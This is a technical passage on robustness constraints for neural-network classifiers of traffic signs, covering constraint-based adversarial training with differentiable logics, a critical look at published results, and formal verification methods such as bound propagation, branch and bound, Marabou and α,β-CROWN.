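Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with an allowance of εL, and strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the fixed value is above 0.5. Neither standard nor classification robustness implies the other. In an example from Casadio and colleagues, a network gives an unclear digit a 51% chance of being a 7. If a perturbation lowers that to 49%, the prediction changes to a 9, which breaks classification robustness even though the output has barely changed. If the perturbation instead raises it to 91%, the prediction is still a 7, but the output has changed enough to break standard robustness.

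To see how the group constraint differs, suppose a classifier assigns an image of a 30 km/h sign probabilities of 0.50 for "30", 0.49 for "50" and 0.01 for "stop". The table shows four possible outputs for altered copies of the image, with δ = 0.02 and an allowance of 0.1 for standard robustness.

| 30 / 50 / stop | Group constraint holds here | Speed limits have at least 0.98 | "30" has the largest probability | No probability moves by more than 0.1 |
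|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 / 0.50 / 0.01 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 0.05 / 0.94 / 0.01 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 0.50 / 0.47 / 0.03 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 0.005 / 0.005 / 0.99 | yes | no | no | no |

The first two copies change the predicted speed limit, which the group constraint permits. In the third, the prediction is right and nearly unchanged, but the probability of the speed limits has fallen to 0.97. The classifier confidently assigns the last copy to the wrong group. The label-free constraint holds at that point, but it cannot hold on the whole ball, because the probability of the speed limits must pass through the forbidden range between the original image and the last copy. Strong classification robustness with a value of 0.52 fails even for the original image.

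None of the three properties (the group constraint, standard robustness and classification robustness) therefore implies another, but stronger versions of the last two do imply the group constraint. If the true class keeps a probability of at least 0.98 throughout the ball, its group does too. Standard robustness suffices only if it limits each class to a very small change, because changes to single classes can add up. If the eight speed limits have a total probability of 0.99 at the original image, each may lose at most 0.00125 to guarantee that the group keeps at least 0.98.

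Lipschitz robustness can even conflict with the group constraint. Suppose the largest pixel difference between two images from different groups is d, and the constraint holds on both balls with the right groups. A group probability must then fall from 1 − δ to δ in the gap between the balls, which has a width of d − 2ε. This requires:

L ≥ (1 − 2δ) / (d − 2ε)

For d = 0.2 and δ = 0.02, L must be at least 4.8 if the constraint holds only at the two images, and at least about 13 if it holds on balls of radius 16/255. A larger guaranteed radius therefore makes the classifier change more abruptly between the balls.

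Casadio and colleagues found that two definitions of robustness can give very different results for the same network. They trained a small network on ten classes of German traffic signs with a loss for Lipschitz robustness, then used the verifier Marabou to check 200 test images with a radius of 0.1. Standard robustness held for 97.0% of the images and classification robustness for 4.5%. The gap depends partly on the limit set for standard robustness, which allowed output scores between −100 and 100 to change by up to 10.

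## 2024 to 2025: training against attacks on the group constraint

Ordinary training often fails to make the group constraint hold on a whole ball. In an experiment that Flinkow and colleagues published in *Science of Computer Programming* in 2025, a conventionally trained network classified 98.66% of the German test signs correctly, but an attack found a violation within a radius of 16/255 for 36.39% of the images. Running such attacks during training cut this share to between 6% and 11% and barely changed prediction accuracy. In an earlier version of the experiment, from 2024, the reported loss of accuracy was severe.

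### The training loop

Fischer and colleagues introduced the method with DL2 in 2019. They describe it as a game between an optimizer, which proposes weights for the network, and an adversary, which looks for counterexamples. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. For each image x, keep the weights fixed and search the ball for a point x* that violates the constraint.
3. Compute the constraint loss at x*.
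4. Keep x* fixed and change the weights by one gradient step that lowers the loss.

The 2019 search minimises the loss of the negated constraint. For the group constraint, the negation states that at least one group probability lies strictly between δ and 1 − δ. Let d(s) be the distance from s to this forbidden range, with d(s) = 0 inside it. DL2 translates "at least one" as a chain of "or", so the loss is a product (again leaving out the jumps that strict inequalities add):

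L(not φ) = Π_g d(s_g)

For the 30 km/h sign from the first section, with group probabilities of 0.986, 0.010 and 0.004 and δ = 0.02, the product is 0.006 × 0.010 × 0.016, or about one millionth. This small value doesn't hinder PGD, which uses only the sign of the gradient. The loss reaches zero as soon as one group enters the forbidden range, so the violation this search finds may be small.

Fischer and colleagues use projection to keep x* in the ball, rather than including this requirement in the formula with its own loss. They explain that the sum of the two losses would be hard to minimise, because the losses have different magnitudes and gradient steps tend to reduce only one of them. The same method works for other convex regions with a fast projection, such as line segments.

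Flinkow and colleagues instead search for the point with the largest constraint loss L_C:

x* = the point x′ in B(x; ε) that maximises L_C(x′)

total loss = λ_P · cross-entropy at x + λ_C · L_C at x*

In their 2024 version, Flinkow and colleagues call this equivalent to minimising the loss of the negation. The two methods have the same aim but different gradients. L_C is zero and flat where the constraint holds, so its gradient gives no direction to a search that starts there.

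In the traffic-sign example, the original image has a cross-entropy of −log(0.566) = 0.569. Suppose the attack finds the altered image from the first section, where the speed limits have a probability of 0.951 and "no passing" has 0.045. Its DL2 loss is 0.027 for the first group and 0.023 for the second, or 0.050 in total. If the two terms have equal weights, the constraint contributes only 8% of the total loss.

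Training computes the cross-entropy on the original image and only the constraint loss on the altered image, x*. Ordinary adversarial training would compute the cross-entropy on the altered image, using the true label. Here the label does not directly influence the output at x*, so the training step can reinforce a prediction of the wrong group, as it could on unlabelled images in 2019.

The attack slows training because every search step requires computing a gradient. Flinkow and colleagues used Auto-PGD with 20 to 40 steps and 3 to 70 random restarts, which takes between 60 and 2,800 gradients per image if every restart runs in full, compared with one in ordinary training. The 30 networks in their published tables took almost 59 hours on one graphics card, or about two hours each. They doubled the number of steps for the final tests, so the attack was somewhat stronger than in training.

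Even a long search gives no guarantee, because the loss at x* is only a lower bound on the largest loss in the ball. Training can reduce the loss at x* to zero while another point in the ball still has a higher loss.

### Balancing the two losses

In 2023, Flinkow and colleagues had chosen the constraint's weight by training with 15 different values. They now used GradNorm, a method by Chen and colleagues that adjusts the weights during training. GradNorm was designed for networks that learn several tasks at once. It adds a penalty when the gradient from one task is much larger or smaller than those from the others, so that all tasks progress at similar rates. Its asymmetry parameter controls how strongly it evens out these rates.

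The two weights always add up to 2. If the cross-entropy gradient were four times as long as the constraint-loss gradient, weights of 0.4 and 1.6 would make their contributions equal. According to Flinkow and colleagues, GradNorm matches or beats an exhaustive search over fixed weights, and it allows a fairer comparison of the logics than a single shared weight would.

It can also fail. In the 2024 version, Flinkow and colleagues show an MNIST run in which the constraint's weight fell until it became negative, and constraint accuracy later dropped sharply. With a negative weight, lowering the total loss means raising the constraint loss, so the network is trained to violate the constraint. They attribute the failure to one task being too easy and recommend stopping training before it happens.

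Li and colleagues have another way to avoid choosing weights. Their loss divides the squared violation by a spread that they re-estimate from the average violation. As the network gets closer to satisfying the constraint, the spread shrinks, so a violation of a given size adds more to the loss. They do not report testing this method on traffic signs under attack.

### The published traffic-sign results

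For the published experiment, Flinkow and colleagues used a convolutional network with a spatial transformer, a component that learns to shift, rotate or rescale the image before classification. They trained it for 50 epochs, with random rotations, crops and colour changes to limit overfitting. The constraint covered the six groups, with δ = 0.02 and a radius of 16/255.

| Training | Prediction accuracy | Constraint accuracy (random points) | Constraint security (attack) |
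|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 98.66% | 96.64% | 63.61% |
| DL2 | 98.27% | 98.77% | 88.61% |
| Gödel | 98.32% | 98.85% | 93.58% |
| Łukasiewicz | 98.05% | 98.95% | 94.21% |
| Product (called Reichenbach in the paper) | 98.27% | 98.87% | 92.77% |
| Yager | 98.23% | 99.15% | 93.08% |

Every logic raised constraint security by at least 25 percentage points. Prediction accuracy fell by 0.34 to 0.61 points, which Flinkow and colleagues consider not noteworthy. On 12,630 test images, however, the number of misclassified signs rose from about 169 to between 212 and 246, an increase of roughly 25% to 46%.

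The gain extends to images that the network classifies correctly. With the Łukasiewicz logic, at most 1.95% of the images were misclassified and the attack found violations on at most 5.79%, so at least 92.26% were classified correctly and had no violation that the attack could find. For the baseline, this share is at most 63.61%.

The four fuzzy logics score within 1.5 points of each other in constraint security. That difference is too small to rank them, given one training run per logic and only about 420 physical signs in the test set. DL2 scores four to six points lower, although it had the best combined score in 2023. Shadow-lifting does not explain the order, because only DL2 and the product logic have this property. Flinkow and colleagues conclude that strong gradients matter more than such theoretical properties.

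The Łukasiewicz logic has a defect that the table does not reveal. In 2023, all fuzzy logics shared the product version of "or", but in the published experiment each used its own. The Łukasiewicz "or" adds two truth values and caps the result at 1. The comparison rule had also lost its constant of 0.05. For a group probability s between the thresholds, the new rules give:

truth of "s ≤ δ or s ≥ 1 − δ" = min(1, 2δ/(s + δ) + 2s/(1 − δ + s))

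At s = 0.93 and δ = 0.02, the two terms are 0.042 and 0.974. Their sum exceeds 1, so the formula counts as fully true even though 0.93 is in the forbidden range. The same happens for every s between about 0.90 and 0.98. If the speed-limit group has s = 0.93 and the other five groups have 0.014 each, the image violates the constraint but the loss is zero.

This calculation makes the 94.21% somewhat doubtful. Flinkow and colleagues define the attack by the constraint loss, which differs between logics, and do not specify which loss they used in the final tests. If they tested each network with its own logic, the attack on the Łukasiewicz network could have missed violations of this kind. Testing all six networks with the same set of attacks would remove the doubt.

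Neither the 2024 version nor the published version reports accuracy by group or by sign, or counts group-level errors. The rarest classes have about 60 test images each, so the Łukasiewicz network's 77 additional errors could include every test image in one of them. The tables also do not show which group dominated on the attacked images, so the successes could include confident switches to the wrong group.

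### The figures from 2024

The first version of the comparison, from July 2024, had a different traffic-sign experiment, which used a VGG16 network, δ = 0.02 and a stated radius of 0.6. The full results appear on a poster, *Differentiable Logics for Machine Learning* by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan.

| Training | Prediction accuracy | Constraint satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 34.76% | 99.39% |
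| Yager | 33.44% | 90.06% |
| DL2 | 31.92% | 84.12% |
| Product | 28.00% | 79.76% |
| Łukasiewicz | 34.13% | 74.54% |
| Baseline | 56.73% | 22.15% |

The same table appears in Flinkow's 2024 talk *Differentiable Logics for Machine Learning with Logical Constraints in Practice* and in the symposium paper *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models* by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan. None of its figures appear in the published version. The revision replaced the network, cut the stated radius to about a tenth of its earlier value, changed the attack from PGD to Auto-PGD, and split constraint satisfaction into separate measures for random and attacked points. Because these changes were made together, the two tables cannot show which one restored the accuracy.

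In the published version, a radius of 16/255 clearly means 16 of 255 brightness steps. The 2024 documents do not give the scale for their radius of 0.6, which matters for interpreting the older figures. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.6 allows changes of up to 153 steps, enough to turn black into a fairly light grey. But many programs first subtract the average from each pixel value and divide by the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of a quarter of the brightness range, 0.6 would correspond to 0.15 of that range, or 38 steps.

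On the scale from 0 to 1, every ball contains the mid-grey image, so by the overlap argument the same group must dominate on every ball where the constraint holds. The Gödel network would then have the same dominant group for 99.39% of the test images. Speed limits, the largest group, make up about a third of the images. To reach a prediction accuracy of 34.76%, the network would have to classify nearly all speed limits correctly and nearly all other signs incorrectly. This is hard to believe, since the same design reached only 56.73% without the constraint.

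An MNIST experiment from the same version supports the same conclusion. It required that no output probability change by more than 0.01 within a stated radius of 0.8. Flinkow and colleagues report that a network trained with DL2 met this requirement for 95.42% of the images without losing prediction accuracy. If the radius were on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, the mid-grey image would lie within it for every digit, so each output probability could differ by at most 0.02 between any two images that met the requirement. A network with such similar outputs could hardly tell the digits apart.

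The baseline results also look too good for a strong attack at that radius. In 2024, 32.37% of the digits met the requirement without constraint training. In the published version, Flinkow and colleagues halved the stated radius and allowed changes ten times as large, yet only 0.02% did so under attack. Either the 2024 balls were smaller than their stated radius suggests, or the tests missed most violations. Flinkow and colleagues define the 2024 measure only as the percentage of the constraint being satisfied, so it may even refer to random points.

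### Why accuracy fell in 2024

Flinkow and colleagues attribute the loss of prediction accuracy to a known conflict between accuracy and robustness. If the radius was 0.6 on the 0-to-1 scale, a real conflict is certain, because the balls around any two images would overlap. If it was 0.6 on a standardised scale, the conflict would affect fewer pairs of images, mainly dark or low-contrast ones. The published results show that the constraint itself need not reduce accuracy much at a radius of 16/255.

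The 2024 baseline also had a problem unrelated to the constraint. In a second experiment in the poster, on the same traffic signs but with a different constraint, the network without constraint training reached 94.68%, which is 38 points higher. Flinkow and colleagues describe the same VGG16 design and 50 epochs of training for both. They used two learning rates and two batch sizes across their experiments, and an unsuitable combination could explain the gap. A network that is still learning to recognise signs is also more likely to strengthen the wrong group when a second loss pushes it towards confident outputs.

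GradNorm, which weighted the losses, may have added to the drop, since it can become unstable. The rule for choosing the reported epoch also allowed large drops in prediction accuracy. Flinkow and colleagues picked the epoch from the last tenth of training with the largest product of prediction accuracy and constraint accuracy. Under this rule, the Gödel network's prediction accuracy of 34.76% and constraint accuracy of 99.39% rank above a prediction accuracy of 56.73% and a constraint accuracy of 60%.

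Two artificial classifiers show how weak the constraint is, since both satisfy it on every ball. The first gives the 50 km/h limit a probability of 0.99 for every image, so it is right only for the 750 of 12,630 test images in that class, which is the most common one. The second always gives the speed limits a total probability of 0.99 but identifies the correct limit whenever the sign shows one.

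| Classifier | Prediction accuracy | Constraint satisfied | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50 km/h | 5.9% | 100% | 0.059 |
| Always a speed limit, limits read correctly | about 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Baseline, 2024 | 56.73% | 22.15% | 0.126 |
| Gödel, 2024 | 34.76% | 99.39% | 0.345 |
| Łukasiewicz, published | 98.05% | 94.21% | 0.924 |

The classifier that recognises only speed limits scores higher than four of the five constrained networks from 2024 and nearly matches the fifth, the Gödel version. Those networks may have behaved the same way, though their scores don't prove it. They cannot be relying on this shortcut for unaltered images, where at least 98% of their predictions are correct.

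The 2024 version also included a test on CIFAR-100 with a stated radius of 0.2. The product logic did best, raising constraint accuracy from 45.49% to 72.75% while prediction accuracy fell from 32.16% to 25.62%. The threshold, δ = 0.09, was too loose to force a network to concentrate its probability in one of the 20 groups. A network can satisfy the constraint and predict the correct class by giving that class a probability of 0.09 and spreading the rest evenly over the other groups. The published version omits this experiment.

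### Satisfying a rule the easy way

Constant classifiers are an extreme case of what Li and colleagues call shortcut satisfaction. A rule of the form "if A then B" has an obvious shortcut, because it is true whenever A is false.

In a published comparison of eight logics, Flinkow and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ten rules such as "if 'cat' has a probability of at least 0.1, then 'dog' is at least as probable as 'frog'". The baseline's prediction accuracy was 62.83%. With five of the logics, accuracy fell to between 13% and 19%, little better than guessing among ten classes. They explain that these networks kept the probability of "cat" low even for images of cats.

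They could not do so for all classes at once. Ten probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all be below 0.1, so at least one rule always applies. A network can still satisfy all ten rules for every image by always predicting the same class and satisfying that class's rule. The Łukasiewicz network satisfied the rules under attack for 97.07% of the images, but its prediction accuracy was 18.66%. DL2 avoided the collapse and raised prediction accuracy slightly, to 65.54%, but satisfied the rules under attack for only 61.69% of the images.

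The group constraint has no "if", so a network cannot satisfy it by making a premise false, but it can take a shortcut by choosing the same group too often. Training on labelled images discourages this, and a well-trained network is unlikely to abandon correct predictions. For the "if … then" experiments, Flinkow and colleagues first trained for ten epochs without the constraint so that the networks could learn to predict accurately. They do not mention such a warm-up for the group constraint, where it might have helped the weak network of 2024.

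Li and colleagues propose a remedy that gives each part of an "or" its own adjustable weight. For one group between the thresholds, their loss would be:

τ · (s − δ) + (1 − τ) · (1 − δ − s)

The slope with respect to s is 2τ − 1. If τ starts at one half, the constraint at first pushes the group neither up nor down, so the cross-entropy can determine the direction. Training then shifts the weight towards the smaller term, which favours the nearer threshold. In their example with unlabelled images of the digit 6, this method reached 98.8% accuracy on that digit, comparable to training with all labels.

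For the group constraint, the benefit would depend on the labels taking effect early enough. In the earlier example of a boy, where vehicles score 0.55 and people 0.35, the weights would eventually strengthen vehicles, the wrong group, as DL2 does.

### Other regions and properties

*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow et al., 2025) extends the training loop to rules of the form "if the input lies in this region, then the output satisfies this formula". The region can be a box with separate lower and upper limits for each input value, and a modified Auto-PGD searches it for violations. GradNorm again balances the losses.

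They cited the group constraint as a reason to support complex output formulas but did not test it. Their MNIST experiment used standard robustness, which required that no output probability change by more than 0.05 within a radius of 0.3.

| Measure | Baseline | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction accuracy | 99.30% | 96.96% | 86.27% |
| Constraint accuracy | 85.64% | 98.08% | 99.15% |
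| Constraint security | 0.49% | 92.38% | 92.18% |

The rise from 0.49% to 92.38% shows that the loop can work well for a property that ordinary training almost never satisfies. It is weak evidence about groups, because standard robustness does not imply the group constraint. Accuracy also fell more than it did for traffic signs, by 2.3 points with DL2 and 13 with fuzzy logic. In the published comparison, which used a radius of 0.4 and an allowance of 0.1 on MNIST, fuzzy logic gave better constraint security, 93.47% against 80.82%. The better choice of logic therefore seems to depend on task details even when the data and the type of property stay the same.

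For traffic signs, the more flexible regions may be the most useful addition. A box can let the pixels in one small rectangle take any value from 0 to 1 and hold all other pixels fixed. It contains every image that a sticker could produce by covering exactly that rectangle. A ball of radius 16/255 does not contain all of these images. Training would need a separate box for each possible position and size of the sticker, and Flinkow and colleagues did not try this. Their application was a controller for a gliding drone. One rule required the drone to pitch down when far above its intended path, and training with DL2 raised constraint security for that rule from 34.38% to 98.44%.

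## How a bound on a summed probability is proved

To prove the group constraint for an image, a verifier must bound a sum of softmax probabilities over the whole perturbation ball. Most verifiers are designed for an easier task. They handle piecewise linear networks, usually ones whose hidden layers use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The ball then splits into regions where every logit is a linear function of the pixel values. The claim to prove is usually linear too, for example that the true class has the largest logit. The verifier can ignore softmax when proving this, because softmax doesn't change the order of the classes. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, write that most research has dealt with the logits of such networks and that few researchers have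 studied proofs about the softmax outputs.

A group probability depends on the differences between logits, so the verifier has to account for softmax. Softmax's exponentials are curved everywhere, and its division makes each probability depend on all 43 logits. Even without softmax, verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

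Bounding each class separately and adding the results gives a poor bound. Suppose that each logit in the five-class example from the first section can move by 0.1 in either direction. The lowest possible probabilities of the three speed limits are then 0.516, 0.300 and 0.064, which add up to 0.880. But the three cannot all be at their lowest in the same image, because "30" is lowest when "50" is high. Their total never falls below 0.983, so the constraint holds at δ = 0.02 although the separate bounds suggest that it might not. (This calculation and the other worked examples below do not come from the papers.)

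### One inequality for the whole constraint

A change of scale removes the division. Let S be the sum of exp(z_k) over the classes in group g, and T the sum over all other classes. The group probability is S/(S + T), and it is at least 1 − δ exactly when S/T is at least (1 − δ)/δ. Taking logarithms gives:

D = LSE(g) − LSE(rest) ≥ ln((1 − δ)/δ)

LSE (log-sum-exp) is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials. For δ = 0.02, the right-hand side is ln 49, or 3.89. In the five-class example, LSE is 4.555 for the speed limits and 0.313 for the other two classes, so D is 4.24 and the constraint holds. In the altered image, the logit of "no passing" rises to 1.5, so D drops to 2.98 and the constraint fails.

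If no class belongs to two groups, one such inequality is enough for all the groups, because a group with a summed probability of at least 0.98 leaves at most 0.02 for the others. In a continuous network, the dominant group cannot change within a ball on which the constraint holds. The verifier can therefore run the network once on the original image, note the dominant group and try to prove that D stays at or above 3.89 for that group.

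For an image without a dominant group, such as a clear stop sign under the four groups of 2023, the verifier needs a separate upper bound for each group to show that D never exceeds −3.89.

### Linear queries

A verifier that accepts only linear claims can still test D approximately, because the log-sum-exp of n logits is at least the largest logit and at most the largest plus ln n. The 2023 speed-limit group has 9 classes, leaving 34 others. Let the gap be the largest speed-limit logit minus the largest logit among the other 34.

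- If the gap is at least 3.89 + ln 34 = 7.42 everywhere in the ball, the constraint holds there.
- If the gap is below 3.89 − ln 9 = 1.69 anywhere in the ball, the constraint fails there.
- If the smallest gap lies between these values, the linear test decides nothing.

The upper value allows for the worst case, in which all 34 other classes tie. If only one of them has a noticeable probability, a gap of 7.42 corresponds to a group probability of 0.9994, so the test can require far more than 0.98. The same problem occurs in the five-class example, which has three speed limits and two other classes. The two values there are 4.58 and 2.79. The original image satisfies the constraint, but its gap of 4.0 lies between them, so the test is undecided even without a perturbation.

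To prove a gap of 7.42, the verifier searches for a counterexample, an image where one of the 34 other classes has a logit that none of the nine speed limits exceeds by 7.42. Each of the 34 classes gets its own query, with nine linear inequalities that must all hold at once. With a limit of 30 seconds per query, one image could take up to 17 minutes. The standard file format of the annual verification competition describes counterexamples as groups of inequalities joined by "or", so all 34 queries fit into one file.

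A simpler version uses only the speed limit with the largest logit at the original image, say 30 km/h, and requires its logit to exceed each of the other 34 by 7.42. Each query then has a single inequality. But this version can fail when the logit for "50" exceeds the logit for "30" somewhere in the ball, even though the group constraint allows this.

If a search finds a point with a gap below 7.42, the tester can compute D there directly. A value below 3.89 is a real violation, but a higher value does not settle whether one exists.

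### Bounds for a network with two pixels

A network small enough to check by hand shows how verifiers bound D. It has two pixels, a and b, two hidden neurons and two classes:

r₁ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

r₂ = ReLU(a − b)

logit of "speed limit" = 4.15 − r₁

logit of "stop" = r₂

With one class on each side, D is the difference between the logits, 4.15 − r₁ − r₂. Both pixels are 0.5 in the original image, so both neurons output 0, D is 4.15, and "speed limit" has a probability of 0.984. The ball has a radius of 0.1, so each pixel can range from 0.4 to 0.6.

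Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, layer by layer. The inputs to both neurons lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so their outputs lie between 0 and 0.2, and D is at least 4.15 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 3.75. This is too low to prove the constraint. The bound is loose because r₁ and r₂ are never both 0.2; r₁ reaches 0.2 only when b is 0.6, and r₂ only when b is 0.4.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the pixels. Between −0.2 and 0.2, the ReLU function never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints, so ReLU(t) ≤ 0.5t + 0.1. Using this line for both neurons gives:

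r₁ + r₂ ≤ 0.5(a + b − 1) + 0.1 + 0.5(a − b) + 0.1 = a − 0.3

The pixel b cancels out. Since a is at most 0.6, the sum is at most 0.3 and D is at least 3.85, which is better but still short of 3.89. In a deeper network, the verifier repeats this substitution from the output back to the pixels. The result is a linear function of the pixels, whose minimum over the ball is its value at the original image minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

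Branch and bound splits the problem into cases with tighter bounds. For a ReLU neuron, the natural split is at 0, because the function is linear on each side.

1. If a + b ≤ 1, then r₁ is 0. Since r₂ is at most 0.2, D is at least 3.95.
2. If a + b ≥ 1, then r₁ is exactly a + b − 1. With the straight line for r₂, D is at least 3.85, so this case needs another split.
   - If a ≤ b, then r₂ is 0 and r₁ is at most 0.2, so D is at least 3.95.
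   - If a ≥ b, then r₁ + r₂ = 2a − 1, which is at most 0.2, so D is again at least 3.95.

Every case now clears 3.89, so the constraint holds on the whole ball.

| Method | Lower bound on D | Guaranteed probability of "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 3.75 | 0.977 |
| Linear bounds | 3.85 | 0.979 |
| Linear bounds with two splits | 3.95 | 0.981 |

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) showed that several earlier verification methods are special cases of branch and bound. The running time depends on the number of splits, since each split can double the number of cases. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs many cases in parallel on a graphics card. The α stands for adjustable slopes in the straight-line bounds, which the program tunes by gradient steps, and the β for a technique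 that includes each split's conditions in the bound.

### Marabou and Vehicle

Marabou, the verifier that Flinkow and colleagues used on small MNIST networks, searches for a counterexample instead. It combines linear programming with satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which finds values that meet a mix of logical and arithmetic conditions. In the two-pixel network, a counterexample would need pixels between 0.4 and 0.6 with r₁ + r₂ above 0.26. Each neuron adds the condition that either its input is at most 0 and its output is 0, or its input is at least 0 and its output equals its input.

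Choosing one option for each neuron leaves a problem with only linear conditions, which is easy to solve. There are four combinations, and r₁ + r₂ does not exceed 0.2 in any of them, so no counterexample exists and the constraint holds. With 1,000 neurons there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, but the solver can discard a huge number of them at once when the options chosen so far contradict each other.

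For their 2026 work on *Quantitative Linear Logic*, Flinkow and colleagues wrote properties in Vehicle, a specification language for neural networks, and used it to run the verifier Marabou. They chose Marabou because it accepts a wider range of properties than some other verifiers, but their group constraint still doesn't involve summed probabilities. It applies to Fashion-MNIST, where some classes are clothing and others are footwear. If the true class is in one of these groups, its logit must be at least as large as every logit in the other.

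This constraint is linear, but like the test of Zhang and Evans it compares single logits, so an image can pass even if the footwear classes together have most of the probability. Adding a margin would bring it closer to the group constraint. Fashion-MNIST has three footwear classes, so proving that the true clothing class's logit exceeds each of theirs by at least 3.89 + ln 3 = 4.99 would prove that clothing is at least 49 times as probable as all footwear combined.

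### Tighter bounds on softmax

The linear test can be undecided because it replaces each log-sum-exp with its largest logit. Better replacements exist. The log-sum-exp function is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, so a plane that touches it at one point lies below it everywhere else. For the speed limits in the five-class example, the plane that touches at the original image gives:

LSE(speed limits) ≥ 0.574·z₃₀ + 0.348·z₅₀ + 0.078·z₈₀ + 0.885

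Each of the three weights is that sign's share of the group's probability in that image. There, the right-hand side equals the exact value, 4.555, whereas the largest logit is 4.0. Using this plane for the speed limits and the old bound for the other two classes raises the provable value of D at the original image from 3.31 to 3.86, just short of the required 3.89.

The log-sum-exp of the other classes needs an upper bound, but a tangent plane gives only a lower bound. One upper bound from Wei and colleagues replaces each exponential with the straight line between its values at the two ends of the logit's range. This bound is tighter when the ranges are narrower. If every logit can vary by 0.5 in either direction, the bound overestimates the log-sum-exp by 0.12 when all logits are in the middle of their ranges. If they can vary by 3, the error is 2.31, more than half of the 3.89 that the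 proof requires.

Wei and colleagues bounded single class probabilities, not group sums. They compared several bounds and proved that their upper bound based on log-sum-exp is never looser than one that treats the sum of exponentials and the division as separate steps. In one experiment, they bounded from above the average cross-entropy that an attacker could cause in a set of five networks trained on MNIST. At a radius of 2/256, the new bounds lowered this limit from 0.265 to 0.251, while the average cross-entropy on unaltered images was 0.105. The time per image rose from about 11 to 92 seconds, but they used a general-purpose solver and do not present these times as the best possible.

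The benefit was much greater for networks with softmax inside their attention layers, which combine information from different parts of an image. For one such network, the share of MNIST images proved robust at a radius of 6/256 rose from 11.0% to 46.0%. This is probably because an error in an early layer can grow as it passes through later ones. The group constraint applies softmax only at the output, so the smaller gain is probably the better guide to how much it would benefit.

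### Splitting functions other than ReLU

Another approach treats D as one more layer of the network. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) combine the network f with an output function s and try to prove that h(x) = s(f(x)) is positive throughout the ball. For the group constraint, h would be D − 3.89.

GenBaB, which is part of α,β-CROWN, extends branch and bound to functions such as the exponential, the sine and multiplication. Splitting the input range of an exponential brings the straight-line bounds closer to the curve, although the function is still nonlinear on each part. In the example with logits that vary by 3, halving each range cuts the error at the midpoint of each half from 2.31 to 0.86.

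Before verification starts, GenBaB finds good splitting points for many possible ranges and stores them in a table, so it does not always split a range in the middle. A good point leaves little area between the upper and lower lines on both sides. To decide which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates how much each split would improve the final bound, reusing linear bounds from its first pass.

| Network or task | Cases | Proved without splitting | Proved with GenBaB |
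|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers of 100 neurons, sine function | 100 | 4 | 60 |
| Small vision transformer (one layer, six attention heads) | 92 | 3 | 72 |
| Checks on a power grid | 23 | 16 | 22 |

The first two rows cover CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1/255. Shi and colleagues had already removed the easiest cases and those in which an attack succeeded. When the program chose neurons by an older rule and split in the middle, it proved only 9 of the 100 cases in the first row. The transformer is the most similar to the group constraint, because its attention layers contain exponentials and divisions. The remaining case in the last row has a counterexample, so GenBaB proved every case that could be proved.

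The file format for the power-grid task could not express sines and cosines, so the benchmark's designers built the rules of the grid into the network as extra layers. A tester could add the two log-sum-exp terms in the same way, leaving only the inequality D ≥ 3.89 for the specification. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that α,β-CROWN could then attempt a proof without the linear test's undecided zone. However, their experiments do not include a group constraint, and their radius of 1/255 for CIFAR-10 is a sixteenth of the radius used for the traffic signs.

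### Traffic signs in the verification competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner et al., *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 report lists 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen et al., *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). α,β-CROWN took first place, as it had in 2023 and 2024. Marabou did not enter.

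The competition has a benchmark based on German traffic signs, which Eraşcu and Postovan proposed in 2023. It contains three networks with accuracies of 96.45%, 95.28% and 81.54%. For each network, they picked three test images at random and set five radii from 1 to 15, apparently measured in brightness steps. This gives 45 problems, each with a 480-second time limit. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) reports that only 4 of the 7 tools in the 2023 competition produced results on them.

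Success on this benchmark would be little evidence about the group constraint. The problems test whether the predicted class can change, regardless of group, and nine choices of image are too few to estimate a rate for the whole test set. The networks are also unusual. They restrict weights or neuron outputs to −1 and 1 to save memory and energy, so the outputs can jump when a pixel changes slightly. As with MultiplexNet, the dominant group can then switch inside a ball without violating the constraint. It is therefore better to verify that D stays above 3.89 for the original group, which still rules out such a switch.

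Another benchmark from 2026 shows roughly how much computing time proofs require. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers he had trained to be easy to verify, with 10,000 problems per classifier and a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. About 5% of all problems timed out. The worst network had a timeout rate of 14.33%, even though its perturbation radius was only 2/255.

Programming errors or rounding can also make a verifier's answer wrong. Shi and colleagues point to a published result in which a version of Marabou for networks with smooth activation functions counted 96 of 100 images as proved. An attack finds counterexamples for eight of the 100, so at least four of the proofs are invalid. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and some of its benchmarks contain hidden counterexamples to catch faulty tools. In 2026, the organisers stopped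 accepting counterexamples that lie slightly outside the permitted region.

### Votes pooled by group

Randomized smoothing, the method behind the certified accuracies for shape-based classifiers and CARE, gives a guarantee without bounding the layers of the network at all. The prediction for each noisy copy of the image counts as a vote, and the smoothed classifier returns the class with the most votes. The noise in every pixel value has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Chandrasekaran and colleagues state the guaranteed radius, which Cohen and colleagues had derived:

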